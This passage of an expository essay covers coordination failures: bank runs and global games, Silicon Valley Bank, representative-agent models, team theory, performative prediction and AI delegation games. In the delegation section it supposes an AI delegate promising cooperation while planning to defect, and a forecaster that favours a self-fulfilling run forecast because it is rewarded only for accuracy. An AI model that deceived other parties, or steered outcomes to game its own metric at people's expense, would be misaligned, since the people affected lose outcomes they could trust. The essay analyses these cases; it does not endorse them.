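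Deposit insurance avoids this problem. If the government guarantees the promised payments, a patient depositor will get $1.81 by waiting, whatever the others do, so she waits. Only the people who need cash withdraw, and the bank can pay everyone itself, so the guarantee costs nothing as long as people believe it. Diamond and Dybvig argue that governments are well placed to make such a promise because they can tax people to honour it, even those who have already withdrawn. A private insurer would need large reserves to be equally credible.

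The guarantee is free in this model because the bank's assets are safe. Real banks can lose money on their investments, and Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that insurance may encourage managers to take more risk. They therefore expect deposit insurance to need accompanying regulation. A central bank that lends to banks in trouble could also prevent runs, but if it can choose when to help, depositors may run because they doubt that it will.

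### Does the second equilibrium survive private information?

The model cannot be used to calculate how likely a run is. Goldstein and Pauzner point out in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that it therefore cannot show whether banks make people better off overall. They and several other economists think the problem comes from the unrealistic assumption that all depositors know exactly the same facts and know that they all know them. When depositors have slightly different information, often only one equilibrium remains.

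The method comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993). In a *global game*, payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world, which each player observes with their own small error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with an example in which two players, say Ann and Ben, each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other stays out, where θ measures how good the project is.

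If both players know θ exactly, each invests when θ is above 1 and stays out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does.

Now suppose that Ann and Ben each see only a private reading of θ, with a small random error, and that every value of θ was equally likely beforehand. Ann's best estimate of θ is her own reading, and she thinks Ben's is as likely to be above hers as below it. If her reading is below 0, she stays out. If it is very slightly above 0, she thinks there is nearly an even chance that Ben's is below 0 and he will stay out, so she expects to lose almost a half by investing and stays out too.

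Ben can work this out, so he will not invest at readings slightly above 0 either, and Ann can use that in turn. Once both know that neither will invest below some reading *k*, a player whose reading is exactly *k* thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will stay out. Investing then earns at most *k* − ½ on average, which is negative until *k* reaches ½. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, because a player with a reading just below 1 thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other is certain to invest. Both lines of reasoning stop at ½, so the only strategy left for each player is to invest above ½ and stay out below it.

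This holds for any nonzero errors, however small. The reasoning has to start from the extreme values of θ, even though they may almost never occur.

The surviving equilibrium may well be the worse one. If θ is 0.4, Ann and Ben would each gain 0.4 by investing together, but neither invests. Carlsson and van Damme show that in games with two players and two actions, players reach the *risk-dominant* outcome as the errors shrink toward zero. In a symmetric game, this is the outcome where each player chooses the best action against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. In the assurance game at the start, that action is defecting.

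Under the strict definition, such a loss is no longer a coordination failure, because the game with private errors has no better equilibrium. Goldstein and Pauzner still use the term for runs in which depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to stay. The distinction makes little practical difference to depositors caught in a run, but an economist who accepts the argument can predict when a run will start.

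### When depositors run

In Goldstein and Pauzner's version of the bank, depositors are uncertain how likely the long-term assets are to pay off, and each has a slightly different impression of the odds. Patient depositors withdraw if the prospects are terrible, whatever the others do, and they all wait if the prospects are excellent. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that a single threshold lies between these extremes, and that each patient depositor withdraws if their impression is below it.

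The proof was harder than for Ann and Ben because a depositor's incentive to withdraw rises with the number of others withdrawing only until the bank becomes bankrupt. After that, more people in the queue reduce her chance of being paid, while she gets nothing by waiting, however long the queue is.

A depositor whose impression is exactly at the threshold cannot tell whether other depositors' impressions are better or worse. If the errors in these impressions are very small, she treats every level of withdrawals from 25 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This is enough to calculate the threshold for Diamond's bank, if its assets now pay $2 with some probability and otherwise nothing. For simplicity, the depositors in this table care only about their average payout.

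| Early payment | Chance of success below which patient depositors run | Chance below which they would withdraw even if other patient depositors waited |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| $1.10 | 80% | 57% |
| $1.28 | they run even at 100% | 71% |

With an early payment of $1.10, runs that happen when the bank's investment has a 57 to 80 per cent chance of paying off are panics. Weak prospects trigger them, but patient depositors withdraw only because they expect others to. At 70 per cent, for example, patient depositors would average $1.35 each if they all waited, but they average $1 in the run.

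Diamond's $1.28 payment does much worse. Even if the assets are certain to pay, a depositor at the threshold gets $1.24 on average by withdrawing and only 89 cents by waiting, because the bank will often have nothing left. She would run, and risk-averse depositors would too. They would wait only if the assets' prospects were so good that the bank could sell them early at no loss. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should offer less than it would if runs were impossible. Banks can still be worth having if it is usually efficient to hold their assets to the end.

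Policy changes also work through expectations in these models. Morris and Shin apply the method to speculators who can attack a fixed exchange rate. When errors are very small, a central bank with larger reserves suffers fewer attacks only because speculators expect one another to hold back. The extra reserves do not defeat any attack that takes place.

### Public news can bring back the second equilibrium

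Private errors in depositors' information about the bank leave only one equilibrium because they make it hard to predict what others will do. A public signal makes others easier to predict, since everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. If the signal is precise enough, depositors can again coordinate on either a run or no run.

In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning analyze a game in which people attack a bank or a currency and succeed if the share attacking exceeds the target's strength. The game has only one equilibrium, whatever the public signal, if and only if the standard deviation of the errors in private signals is no more than about 2.5 times the square of the standard deviation of the error in the public signal. For example, reducing the public standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the largest allowable private standard deviation from about 0.1 to 0.025.

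They argue that the two kinds of information are linked. When individuals have better private information, they trade more confidently, and everyone can learn more of it from market prices. In their main model, public information improves so quickly as a result that there are several equilibria whenever private errors are small, the case in which Morris and Shin found only one. Angeletos and Werning get similar results without a market if people can imperfectly observe how many others are attacking.

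Depositors follow share prices, the news and one another, especially in a crisis. This shared information seriously weakens the claim that multiple equilibria disappear once a model is made slightly more realistic. Whether depositors face one equilibrium or two depends on how much of their information they share, and economists must find that out for each case.

### One equilibrium, two places for an economy to settle

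Global games have also changed the theory of slumps. In *Coordinating business cycles*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) start from a mechanism like Cooper and John's, in which firms that expand create demand for one another. Each firm can pay a fixed cost to use a more productive technology, and it gains more from doing so when other firms do the same. If all firms know the state of the economy exactly, there may be both a high-output and a low-output equilibrium. If each firm instead receives a sufficiently precise private signal about that state, there is only one equilibrium.

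The economy can still get stuck, because the equilibrium depends on how much capital firms have built up. When capital is plentiful, firms can coordinate on high output more easily and so invest more, which keeps capital plentiful. Scarce capital perpetuates itself in the same way. The model therefore has two *steady states*, levels of activity at which the economy can remain, although at any moment firms have only one equilibrium. The economy recovers quickly from a small shock, but a large one can push it into the lower steady state, where it stays until a big improvement in productivity or a strong policy lifts it out.

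Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fitted their model to the United States, where output per person never returned to its earlier trend after the 2007–2009 recession. They fed in shocks that reproduced the fall in measured productivity, then let productivity recover. Output, employment, consumption and investment in the model still settled at lower levels, broadly as they did in reality. A temporary shock of that size could therefore have had a permanent effect through coordination, but one episode cannot rule out other explanations for the lost growth.

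In the model, government spending usually does harm because it crowds out private investment. But when the economy is about to slip into the lower steady state, extra spending can raise welfare, with output rising by as much as three dollars per dollar spent. Subsidies to firms' inputs and profits would work better.

They concede that multiple equilibria might return if prices reveal enough information, and leave the question to later research. Guesnerie (2005), in *Strategic substitutabilities versus strategic complementarities*, raises a more basic doubt. Private information makes behaviour easier to predict when people want to do what others do, but it may have the reverse effect when they want to do the opposite. He argues that this second case is often more important in whole economies.

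### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023 after an exceptionally fast run. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, describes how the bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and how those bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, more than 94 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so the insurance that stops runs in Diamond and Dybvig's model covered very little of the money.

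On 8 March the bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. According to Fortune's *The 5 most pressing questions answered about Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* (2023), investment firms including Founders Fund and Union Square Ventures told their companies to withdraw their money in case the bank failed. The next day, customers asked for about $42 billion in eight hours, according to the state regulator, DFPI (2023). That was a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and the regulator closed the bank.

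In its closure order, the regulator described the bank as in "sound financial condition prior to March 9" and attributed its insolvency to the withdrawals (DFPI 2023), which supports the self-fulfilling account. The investment firms' advice also resembles the reasoning of Diamond's patient depositors, who withdraw because others may withdraw first.

The inspector general's review attributes the failure to poor management, rapid growth and large unrealised losses as well as the run, which suggests that the bank was already weak and that depositors did not pick it at random. The failure cost the federal insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, but that loss does not show whether the bank was sound beforehand, because a run can cause losses by forcing a bank to sell assets cheaply.

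Goldstein and Pauzner's theory can explain both sets of facts, since weak banks in their model suffer runs that are still panics. But the model has a single equilibrium because each depositor's information contains a private error, and such errors are hard to find in this case. The bank announced its loss publicly, and its customers belonged to one business community. They spread word of the withdrawals through social media and personal contacts, according to a background paper for the California State Assembly. Diamond had warned that a bank is more exposed to runs when many of its depositors watch the same source of news. Angeletos and Werning's work suggests that the bank could have had two equilibria in these conditions, one of them without a run. The events of March 2023 cannot show whether it did, because nobody can observe what the same depositors would have done if they had expected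 one another to keep their money in the bank.

PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* reports the Federal Reserve's finding that social media helped produce a run in hours, whereas runs in 2008 took days. AI agents that move money for their users might make runs even faster. A faster run leaves a bank less time to reassure depositors or find cash.

### Runs in the laboratory

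Experimenters can hold a bank's condition fixed and change only what depositors know. In *Bank Runs as Coordination Failures*, Garratt and Keister (2009) asked people to leave money in a bank or withdraw it, knowing that too many early withdrawals would make the bank fail. Runs were rare when participants knew how many people would be forced to withdraw, and frequent when that number was uncertain. Participants were also more likely to withdraw if they had several chances rather than one. A bad equilibrium was therefore not enough to cause many runs, since participants mostly avoided it unless they had reason to be unsure how to interpret a withdrawal.

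*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups in a currency-attack game. In some groups everyone knew the state of the economy exactly, and in others each person had a slightly different private signal. Behaviour was about equally predictable in both, although theory implies it should be much harder to predict with shared information, which allows several equilibria, than with private signals, which allow only one. Both kinds of group attacked when conditions passed a threshold. With shared information, the thresholds were further from the global-game prediction and closer to the outcome that paid the players best. Conditions guided people's choices much as global-game theorists expect, even without differences in private information.

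## Can any single-agent model have several equilibria?

A bank can have two equilibria because each depositor decides separately whether to withdraw. A representative agent in macroeconomics makes no such separate decisions, and economists adopted the device partly because the resulting equilibrium is unique. But some models that economists describe as having a representative agent have several equilibria, as do some models of one person. Comparing what economists wanted from a representative agent with what they got helps show whether these models contradict the proof about lone optimisers.

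### Why economists wanted one agent

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the large forecasting models of the day would mislead any government that used them to choose a new policy. Their equations described how people had behaved under old policies, and people would adapt to the new one. Hoover (2001) recounts in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?* that many economists concluded they could trust only models built up from individuals' tastes and the available technology. Nobody can trace the decisions of millions of people, so modellers wrote down one household's decision problem and applied it to national totals.

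Hoover suspects that the habit also comes partly from Frank Ramsey, who asked how much a nation should save and treated the answer as a social planner's choice. Economists later proved that perfectly competitive markets reach efficient outcomes, and that markets can reach any efficient outcome if the government first makes suitable transfers. Since a planner's problem is often easier to solve than a market's, modellers solved the planner's problem and read the result as a description of the market. A representative agent of this kind is the same as Clara. The shortcut relies on perfect competition with no externalities, and that assumption also rules out the slump that Cooper and John described.

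### What adding people up destroys

Kirman argues that assuming a representative agent makes the equilibrium both unique and stable, so that prices return to it after a disturbance. The standard assumptions about individuals guarantee neither uniqueness nor stability.

The Sonnenschein-Debreu-Mantel results explain why a market with many consumers can have several equilibria. A textbook consumer who picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded another never picks the second when she could have afforded the first. If total demand were consistent in this way, the market would almost always have only one equilibrium. But when economists add up many consumers' demands, only three properties are sure to survive. Total demand changes without jumps as prices change. The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they have to sell. Only relative prices matter, so doubling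 every price changes nothing. Debreu proved that any pattern of demand with these three properties could come from some group of textbook consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero.

*Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) shows that an economy with only two people and two goods can have three equilibria. Suppose Ann and Ben each start with 10 apples and 10 bananas. For both of them, each extra apple is worth less than the one before, and apples beyond 20 are worth nothing. The same is true of bananas. Ann gives apples nine times as much weight as bananas, and Ben does the reverse. Solving the paper's model with these numbers gives three prices at which the market clears.

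| Price of a banana, in apples | Ann ends up with | Ben ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 12.9 apples, 0.4 bananas | 7.1 apples, 19.6 bananas |
| 1 | 18 apples, 2 bananas | 2 apples, 18 bananas |
| 3.25 | 19.6 apples, 7.1 bananas | 0.4 apples, 12.9 bananas |

Ann sells bananas, so a higher banana price makes her richer. At a price of 1 she has nearly all the apples she wants, so she uses much of the gain to keep more bananas. Total demand for bananas then rises with their price, so there can be a second equilibrium above that price and a third below it. Ann is best off when bananas are expensive and Ben when they are cheap, so none of the three equilibria is a coordination failure.

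Making people more alike does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Kirman reports his own result with Koch that anything can still happen when everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income. Certain assumptions about how people's tastes and possessions are related do guarantee uniqueness. Toda and Walsh list several, and Kirman cites work by Hildenbrand and Grandmont in which a wide spread of incomes or tastes is enough. A model with many different households can therefore have a single equilibrium, but guaranteeing it takes further assumptions that a model with one consumer does not need.

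Kirman adds that a representative who matches the population today may stop matching it after a change of policy. A new rule limiting borrowing to buy shares, for example, affects only some investors, so the old representative no longer behaves like the total. Tests of such models are also hard to interpret. Consumer spending in the United States varied less than a theory of saving predicted for a single consumer, which looked like evidence against the theory. But Clarida obtained smooth spending from a population of different ages in which everybody followed the theory.

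### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman's example of a representative who buys what the population buys but disagrees with everyone in it comes from Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023), which first circulated in 1984.

Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, gives an example with two consumers who always share total income equally. When the price of one good doubles, each needs 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but the representative consumer needs only 12 per cent more. If incomes rise by 40 per cent when the price doubles, the representative consumer is better off even though both actual consumers are worse off.

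The gap arises because economists infer the representative's preferences from total purchases. To calculate the income that would keep him equally well off as the price rises, they add up the cost of each small increase, which depends on how much of the good people are buying at that point. Jerison's consumers buy much less of the good as soon as they are slightly worse off than at the start. Compensation based on their average purchases soon leaves one of them slightly worse off, and that consumer buys much less. This lowers the calculated cost of the next price increase, so the compensation falls further below what the consumers need, and the other consumer is soon worse off too.

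Jerison does not think economists should stop using representative consumers because of this. In his first example, a payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with the consumers. According to a 2006 version of his paper, large disagreements require a *Giffen good*, which people buy more of when its price rises. The disagreement is also small if the representative divides spending in the same proportions at every income, as in most macroeconomic models. When Jerison looked for the worst case in a comparison between 3 and 6 per cent growth, the compensation consumers needed differed from the representative's by less than 3.4 per cent.

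That is a good defence of using a representative consumer to measure the gains from growth. It does not justify using one to study slumps, because Jerison's consumers have no direct effect on one another, and his bounds do not cover losses from failing to coordinate.

Kirman anticipates another defence, that these models were never meant for coordination problems. This is fair if economists already know that coordination doesn't matter to the question they are asking. But they dispute whether it matters to unemployment, and a model that rules out one answer cannot settle the dispute. Hoover would allow the representative agent as an idealisation, to be judged by how well it predicts. But he thinks its users then lose the right to dismiss other models for lacking foundations in individual behaviour. He compares them to physicists who study a gas as if it were one enormous molecule, although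 no single molecule has a pressure.

### When does a representative agent exist?

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when a representative can have the same kind of preferences as the people represented. Let V(*x*; *a*) be the satisfaction that someone with characteristic *a*, such as a degree of risk aversion, gets from consuming *x*. Give each person *i* a weight λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Jackson and Yariv require that, for some characteristic *ā* and every way of dividing consumption,

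Σ λᵢV(*x*ᵢ; *a*ᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ*x*ᵢ; *ā*).

The left side is the population's average satisfaction, and the right side is the satisfaction of one person who consumes the average. The two are provably equal only if V(*x*; *a*) = *c*·*x* + h(*a*). This means an extra unit of a good must be worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, and the characteristic *a* can only add an amount that doesn't depend on consumption. Economists almost never assume such preferences.

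The condition is looser when everybody consumes the same thing, such as a public park. Satisfaction must then have the form h(*a*)f(*x*) + g(*x*), which still excludes most of the usual functions. Suppose two people with equal weights both consume the same reward and have constant coefficients of relative risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8. Their average satisfaction has a coefficient of 0.5 when the reward is 1 but about 0.24 when it is 100, so no representative with a constant coefficient can match it at both levels.

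A defender could reply that the test for private consumption is too strict. Toda and Walsh show that when everyone has the same constant relative risk aversion and values the goods in the same way, market prices are the same as if one such person owned everything. Jackson and Yariv's condition excludes this case because average satisfaction depends on how people divide the goods, even though prices do not. A representative agent may therefore predict prices well enough but be useless for judging an unequal distribution.

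This whole debate is about variety among people, which coordination failures do not require.

### Many copies of one family

Some models with a representative family have a continuum of equilibria, which economists call *indeterminacy*. *Indeterminacy and Increasing Returns* (Benhabib and Farmer, 1994) shows that self-fulfilling beliefs can drive booms and slumps in such an economy. The follow-up, *Indeterminacy and Sector-Specific Externalities* (Benhabib and Farmer, 1995), explains the mechanism.

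Each firm's productivity depends on how much capital and labour other firms use. For example, a firm that doubles its own capital and labour might double its output, but if all firms double theirs together, each firm's output might rise to 2.3 times its original level. Suppose families expect a high return on investment. They invest more, and the larger capital stock draws more people into work. If the gain from everyone expanding together is large enough, returns rise as expected. Expectations of lower returns can also be self-fulfilling.

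The equations describe one family, which represents many that decide separately. Each family takes the economy-wide averages as given when it makes its plan. Benhabib and Farmer then set those averages equal to the family's own choices, because all the families are alike. Cooper and John used the same method for their symmetric equilibria. The condition of full control fails because the family's returns depend on an average that it cannot choose.

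These models did not fit the evidence easily. The 1994 version needed increasing returns so strong that firms' demand for labour would rise with the wage, and later estimates of increasing returns were lower than the early ones. The 1995 version divides the economy into consumption and investment industries and needs much weaker increasing returns. Farmer (2020) concedes in *The Indeterminacy School in Macroeconomics* that the equilibria in this first generation of models are almost efficient, so the models cannot explain the lasting unemployment of the Great Depression. Later models, in which workers and firms have to search for each other, can produce large losses.

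### One person and her later selves

A single consumer can have a continuum of equilibria even with no other families around. Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, study someone who values a stream of satisfactions *u* at

*u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …),

where β and δ are both below 1. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.95, she gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.665 and the year after 0.632. She therefore values the year after next at 95 per cent of next year. When next year arrives, however, she will value the following year at only 66.5 per cent of the current one. She would like her later self to save more than that self will want to.

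Krusell and Smith treat a saver's selves in different years as players in a game, each correctly predicting what the later ones will do. In the equilibria they construct, her wealth rises in steps towards a final level. If she saves slightly less than the next step requires, next year's self will let her wealth fall back a whole step. Next year's self is indifferent between the two steps, but this year's self wants to avoid the drop because she cares more than next year's self does about later years. She has no reason to save slightly more, because next year's self would spend the extra.

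With these values of β and δ, any final level at which extra savings earn between about 7.5 and 50 per cent a year can be an equilibrium. Krusell and Smith point out that two identical people with the same wealth may therefore save different amounts, although the amount each saves is well defined if the horizon is finite.

This model violates the condition that the agent has a single consistent objective. As β approaches 1, the selves come to agree and the range of returns shrinks to a point. A consumer who could bind her later selves would also face only one decision. Several equilibria amount to a coordination failure only if every self prefers the same alternative.

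### A team with one goal

Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an AI system each maintain half of a program for one operator. Each copy can write its data in an old or a new format, and each cares only about how well the program works.

| | Copy B uses new format | Copy B uses old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy A uses new format** | 4 | 0 |
| **Copy A uses old format** | 0 | 2 |

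Each cell has one number because the copies share one payoff. If both use the old format, a copy that switches alone breaks the program and reduces the payoff from 2 to 0. Each copy's best response to the other is therefore to keep the old format, although both would do better if both switched. This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, with no conflict of interest.

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of such groups in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their sense, a team has one objective, but its members make separate decisions and may have different information. A plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve it alone. The best plan is always person-by-person optimal, but worse plans can be too, such as using the old format in both halves.

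If a team's shared payoff is concave, like a single rounded hill, and changes smoothly with everyone's actions, then any plan that no member can improve alone is the best plan. At such a plan the slope is zero in every member's direction, which on a smooth hill happens only at the top. The argument fails if the hill has a sharp ridge. Suppose two members receive a shared payoff of twice the lower effort minus half the total effort, much as in Bryant's economy. Starting from equal efforts, one member adding a unit alone lowers the payoff by 0.5, but both adding a unit raises it by 1.

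Even if identical copies choose alike, they may both choose the old format. If each copy could count on the other to make the same choice, it would compare 4 with 2 and choose the new format, but that amounts to making one decision for both halves. If the copies have seen different files, or their outputs are partly random, neither can be sure that the other will match its choice. A copy that thinks the other will keep the old format with a probability above two thirds should keep it too.

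The team again doesn't meet the condition of full control. The operator can restore full control and solve the problem with one instruction telling both copies to use the new format.

Players with different goals sometimes behave as if they were a team maximising a single function. *Potential Games* (Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, 1996) studies games that have such a function, called the *potential*. When one player alone changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma that Ann and Ben played have a potential. In the assurance game, it can be 0 when both cooperate, −1 when only one does and 1 when both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding values are 0, 1 and 3. A single agent maximising the potential would therefore choose mutual defection in both games. A modeller can describe the players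 in such a game as one optimising agent, but maximising the potential need not be good for any of them.

### A learner that climbs in small steps

Now let a single learning system control both halves of the program. It uses the new format in the first half with probability *p* and in the second with probability *q*, independently. Its average payoff is

4*pq* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The system learns by hill climbing, making small changes to *p* and *q* that raise the payoff. Raising *p* helps only if *q* is above one third, and raising *q* helps only if *p* is above one third. If both probabilities start at 0.4, they climb to 1 and the payoff reaches 4, but if both start at 0.3, they fall to 0 and the payoff reaches only 2.

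This system has full control and one objective, but it does not search every plan and stops at a local optimum, a plan better than any nearby one. The result looks like the team's coordination failure, but the remedy is simpler because the system can try a new starting point or a larger step without needing other agents to change too. Training all copies of a system together can therefore turn a coordination problem into a search problem, but it does not guarantee a good solution.

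### A forecaster whose forecasts come true

A predictor can also get stuck because its forecasts affect the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a system publishes the chance that a certain kind of bank will fail. If the forecast is 50 per cent or less, depositors stay and 5 per cent of these banks fail. If it is higher, depositors run and 80 per cent fail. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 80 per cent are therefore both accurate once published, and a system that has been forecasting 80 per cent will keep doing so when it is retrained on the latest data.

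Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They call it *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. In the bank example, both forecasts are stable, but only the forecast of 5 per cent is optimal. The average squared error of a correct probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for 80 per cent and 0.0475 for 5 per cent. A forecaster at 80 per cent would therefore reduce its own error by switching to 5 per cent.

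Retraining misses the better forecast because it compares every candidate on data that the current forecast produced. It takes the depositors' behaviour as given, although the next forecast will change it. Clara, by contrast, compared plans by their full consequences. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the error measure is suitably smooth and curved. The sudden run in the bank example violates the first condition.

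A forecaster that did foresee its own influence could be worse for depositors. If every bank failed in a run, a forecast of certain failure would always be right, so a lone optimiser rewarded only for accuracy would choose the run. It would not be stuck in a bad equilibrium by its own measure, but the original proof requires an objective that rises with depositors' welfare, and this one would not.

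### What one decision covers

None of the five cases contradicts the proof, but they show that "single-agent" is a poor name for the condition it requires. A coordination failure requires interacting choices made in separate decisions, each taking the others as given. Different people, copies of one system, or one person at different times may make those decisions. A decision-maker who settles all the choices in a single decision, comparing every plan by its full consequences under one consistent objective, cannot end up with an outcome that is worse by that objective than another available one.

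The number of types of agent in a model does not determine whether it can have several equilibria. A planner who chooses for a million different households will not produce a coordination failure if her objective rises with everyone's welfare. Benhabib and Farmer's economy has only one type of family but a continuum of equilibria. Farmer's use of the term "representative agent" adds to the confusion, because he applies it to models in which a finite number of infinitely lived families trade with one another, and such models can have several equilibria.

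The same test applies to AI systems. A thousand copies of one system, run by one company for one purpose, are a single agent if one policy fixes what they all do and the company has compared that policy with the alternatives. If each copy instead chooses its own action based on what it expects the others to do, they can all stay with the old format, just as two agents can, even if the company thinks of them as one.

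## Would coordination failures survive if every AI served its operator perfectly?

One company can choose a single policy for all the copies of its AI system, but nobody can do that for a thousand systems that each serve a different operator. Much alignment research studies whether each system does what its operator wants. Even if that research succeeded completely, in the simplest case the operators could still get stuck in any bad equilibrium that was possible before. Real AI systems differ from the simplest case in several ways, some of which help.

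### What one-operator alignment assumes

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally models one-operator alignment as what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The person knows θ, a number that describes what she wants, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn from what she does.

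In one example, a person makes two items and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips whenever θ was above one half. She does better by using her two items to signal what the robot should make. When θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, she makes one of each so that the robot will make 50 of each.

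Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of plans reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, a coordinator who instructs both the person and the robot. This coordinator is in Clara's position, so the best pair of plans cannot be a coordination failure. They acknowledge that a real person and robot may still have trouble coordinating, and leave that problem to later work. For example, the two might settle on a reversed code, in which making two staples means "make paperclips". If only one of them abandoned the code, the robot would make 90 of the wrong item. Both would prefer the obvious code, because the person would no longer have to make two items she doesn't much want.

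Other alignment work starts from the Markov decision process, in which the agent's policy does not change the odds that a given action leads to a given state. Both models contain only one set of goals, and everyone else is part of the environment.

### The substitution argument

In any game, each player could be replaced by an AI *delegate* that pursues that player's payoffs without mistakes and has the same available actions and information. A best response depends only on payoffs, actions, information and what the others do, so each delegate has the same best responses as the player it replaced. The game therefore has exactly the same equilibria as before, including the bad ones.

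| | Ben's AI cooperates | Ben's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's AI cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann's AI defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's AI defects, Ann's AI would serve her badly by cooperating. Like Ann herself, it should cooperate only if it thinks Ben's AI is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Better forecasting does not determine whether the AIs cooperate or defect. If both predict defection, both defect and both predictions are right, and the same is true of cooperation.

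*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyzes this situation using four separate measures. Two describe each delegate: how closely its preferences match its principal's, and how well it pursues them. The other two describe the group: how similar the delegates' preferences are, and how well the delegates work together. If the delegates make no individual mistakes, the last measure runs from 0, when they do no better than their worst equilibrium, to 1, when they reach the best available total. In the table, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1, although each delegate serves its principal perfectly in both. The paper also proves that fixing any three measures leaves the fourth free to take any value.

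They also prove that the loss under perfect delegates can be almost as large as the game's entire range of payoffs. One example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays 100 for mutual cooperation, 101 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves each principal 99 points worse off than mutual cooperation would, in a game where payoffs range from 0 to 101.

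Such losses can also occur when players agree almost entirely about which outcomes are good. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. If both name 100, each gets 100, but either could get 101 by naming 99 instead. The other would then do better to name 98, and the undercutting ends only when both name 2, leaving each with 2 instead of 100.

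Small mistakes can do similar damage in a large group. In the assurance game where cooperation pays only if all eleven players cooperate, suppose every delegate intends to cooperate but defects by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the other ten all cooperate is then about 60 per cent. This is below the two thirds needed to make cooperation worthwhile, so a faithful delegate should defect.

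### What AI delegates can do that people cannot

The substitution argument holds only if payoffs, actions and information stay the same. But AI delegates may act faster than people, exchange more information, bind themselves to a course of action or read one another's code.

Fast delegates can meet more often. Repetition can turn Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and software that deals with the same partner all day easily meets the condition for this. But fast delegates may also settle on constant defection before anyone can intervene. The students in the minimum-effort experiments took about ten rounds to reach the lowest effort, and AI delegates could play that many rounds in under a second.

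Two-way communication removed coordination failures in one set of stag-hunt experiments, but AIs that serve their operators perfectly may have more trouble believing one another. In the table, Ann gains if Ben's AI cooperates, whatever her own AI does. Her AI therefore has a reason to promise cooperation even if it plans to defect, and Ben's AI can work this out. An AI that never lied would be more useful to both operators, but it would sometimes have to put honesty ahead of Ann's immediate interest.

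If Ann's AI can publicly bind itself to cooperate before Ben's AI chooses, the bad equilibrium disappears, because Ben's AI then does best by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben's AI would exploit the same commitment by defecting. In the game with two file formats, commitment can make things worse. If Ann's AI binds itself to format X while Ben's binds itself to Y, both operators get nothing and neither AI can back down.

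Delegates that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each operator submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 4, and an operator who switches to any other program gets at most 2, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, which makes a coordination failure in the strict sense possible for the first time. The operators also have to agree on the exact text, since two programs meant to cooperate will defect against each other if they differ by even one character.

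Sourbut and colleagues count commitment, communication, norms and institutions among the delegates' *collective capabilities*. They prove that if these capabilities are perfect, and each delegate is fully capable and shares its principal's preferences, no other outcome would be better for every principal. Aligning each AI with its operator gives it that operator's preferences and perhaps the individual skill, but doesn't provide the collective capabilities that the result also assumes.

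### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others (externalities). It is *socially aligned* if its goals fit those of society, counting everyone it affects. For example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cares about. If he knows about this effect and keeps using the model anyway, the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

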